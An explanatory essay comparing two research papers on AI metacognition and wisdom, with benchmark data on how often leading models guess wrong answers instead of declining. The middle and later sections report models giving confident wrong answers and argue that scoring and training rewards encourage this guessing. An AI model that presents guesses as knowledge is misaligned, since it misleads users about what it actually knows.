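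Johnson and colleagues have practical reasons for wanting machines to have better metacognition. A machine that recognised an unfamiliar situation could lower its confidence, ask for help or avoid a drastic action. They add that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and hope that wise machines would too. But metacognition alone doesn't make someone care about the common good, since a con artist can also be good at it. In people, metacognition may go with decency because of how people grow up and live together, and a machine has a very different history. Johnson and colleagues list as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

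### One of ten faculties of intelligence

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, classify awareness of one's limits as part of intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of mental tasks that people can. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, propose measuring progress towards it by ten "cognitive faculties": perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Awareness of one's limits falls under metacognition, and the list doesn't include wisdom.

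Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into monitoring, control and self-knowledge, which includes "knowledge of limitations" along with knowledge of one's own memory, learning and habits. Psychologists divide it in people in much the same way. Burnell and colleagues want to give machines and people the same tasks and report what percentage of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education each machine outperforms.

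They include metacognition mainly because research on human thinking suggests it matters for intelligent behaviour. They also expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. That is plausible for metacognition. An assistant that can't tell when its calculations have gone wrong will eventually send out a wrong invoice, even if it is excellent at arithmetic.

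They quote a precedent for their choice, an early description of AGI from a 2007 book that required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" as well as the ability to solve new problems. But usefulness can't be enough to make something part of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues recognise this for speed. A self-driving car that spots a hazard too late is no use, yet they don't make speed a faculty, partly because it depends on things like hardware. Sound judgment about people's lives is useful too, and a machine without it would fail at tasks such as advising a friend. By their test, much of wisdom might therefore belong to general intelligence. If so, we would learn little about whether awareness of limits is part of wisdom from finding that it is part of general intelligence.

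They also remark that knowledge about oneself could be a special case of knowledge about the world. A machine might learn from its documentation that it is bad at counting letters, just as a person might read that people her age have slow reflexes. This sounds like ordinary intelligence, and it would be a much weaker kind of self-knowledge than noticing mid-task that one has lost count.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Johnson and colleagues start from theories of human wisdom, nearly all of which include awareness of limits, so they treat machines' lack of it as a lack of wisdom. Burnell and colleagues count it as part of machines' intelligence because they start from research on human cognition, which includes metacognition. A machine would need to do much the same thing to satisfy either paper. They differ more over whether it matters how the machine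 does it. Burnell and colleagues deliberately assess only what a system can accomplish, so on their approach, whether a rat introspects or has learned which noises tend to bring less reward would matter only if it affected what the rat could do. Johnson and colleagues want to assess the reasoning too, because a machine may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

### How often do machines guess?

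Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The questions cover subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. It varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two Google models had much lower rates, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

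Of all the models the firm had tested, only Claude Fable 5.2 was more factually accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so unusual ignorance doesn't explain why Astra guesses. A machine can therefore know a great deal and still, when it doesn't know the answer, give a wrong one more often than not.

Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. If *h* is the hallucination rate and both figures are written as fractions, the share of right answers is (net score + *h*) ÷ (1 + *h*), and the rest follows:

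| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

These figures are approximate, and the rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. Claude answered more questions correctly, but Gemini had the higher net score because it was wrong much less often. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 93 per cent of Gemini's were right, compared with about 79 per cent of Claude's.

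A low hallucination rate doesn't prove self-knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and so would a parrot that had learned to say "I don't know". Gemini 4 Carbon does better than that, since it answers most of the questions and is usually right when it does. But it might have declined some questions it could have answered. If so, part of the six-point gap in right answers would come from caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

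### Why a guess need not show unawareness

A high rate isn't proof of unawareness either, because guessing often raises the score. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that this gives models, and the companies that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. If training rewards answers in the same way, a model will learn to guess for the same reason that a sensible student answers every question on a multiple-choice exam.

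If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, whether it is worth guessing depends on the rewards:

| | Right | Wrong | Decline | Guessing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 1 | 0 | 0 | *p* > 0 |
| Net score on AA-Omniscience | 1 | −1 | 0 | *p* > 0.5 |
| Foote and Crystal's rats | 6 | 0 | 3 | *p* > 0.5 |

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right. On an ordinary test, guessing earns it 0.3 points on average, while not answering earns nothing. On AA-Omniscience, guessing loses it 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7). A model that learned to guess under the first scoring system might keep guessing under the second, even if some internal signal indicated that the answer was doubtful.

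Some evidence suggests that training can have this sort of effect. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after the final stage of training, which taught it to follow instructions and give answers that people preferred. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before this stage and considerably less so afterwards. The result shows that training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable without removing its knowledge of the subject, though GPT-4 is an old model now and the result doesn't show that anyone rewarded it for guessing.

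Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and they class willingness to take risks as a tendency. A model that could tell it was probably wrong but guessed anyway would have the capability and a bad tendency. It would resemble the surgeon who knows he needs help and carries on, though its reason need not be embarrassment. A model that couldn't tell would resemble the brilliant surgeon who doesn't notice that she is in trouble, yet the two models could hallucinate at the same rate.

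Researchers could separate a model's awareness of its limits from its willingness to answer by adapting a method from the animal experiments. Hampton, and Foote and Crystal, compared how animals did on tests they chose to take and tests they had to take. Researchers could likewise require a cautious model to answer the questions it had declined. If it got nearly all of them wrong, it had declined the right ones, and if it got half of them right, it was too cautious. With a model that guesses freely, they could check whether it was less confident in its wrong answers. If so, it had some awareness of its limits, even though it guessed anyway.

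Even then, people might not agree on what to call the fault. Artificial Analysis counts AA-Omniscience as one of the nine parts of its "Intelligence Index", and its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. So by this measure, a model can become more "intelligent" by guessing less. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), credits GPT-6.2 Astra with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". But his complaint is mainly that it solves extremely hard problems and then fails to work out what the user wanted, and a model could still have that problem if it stopped guessing altogether.
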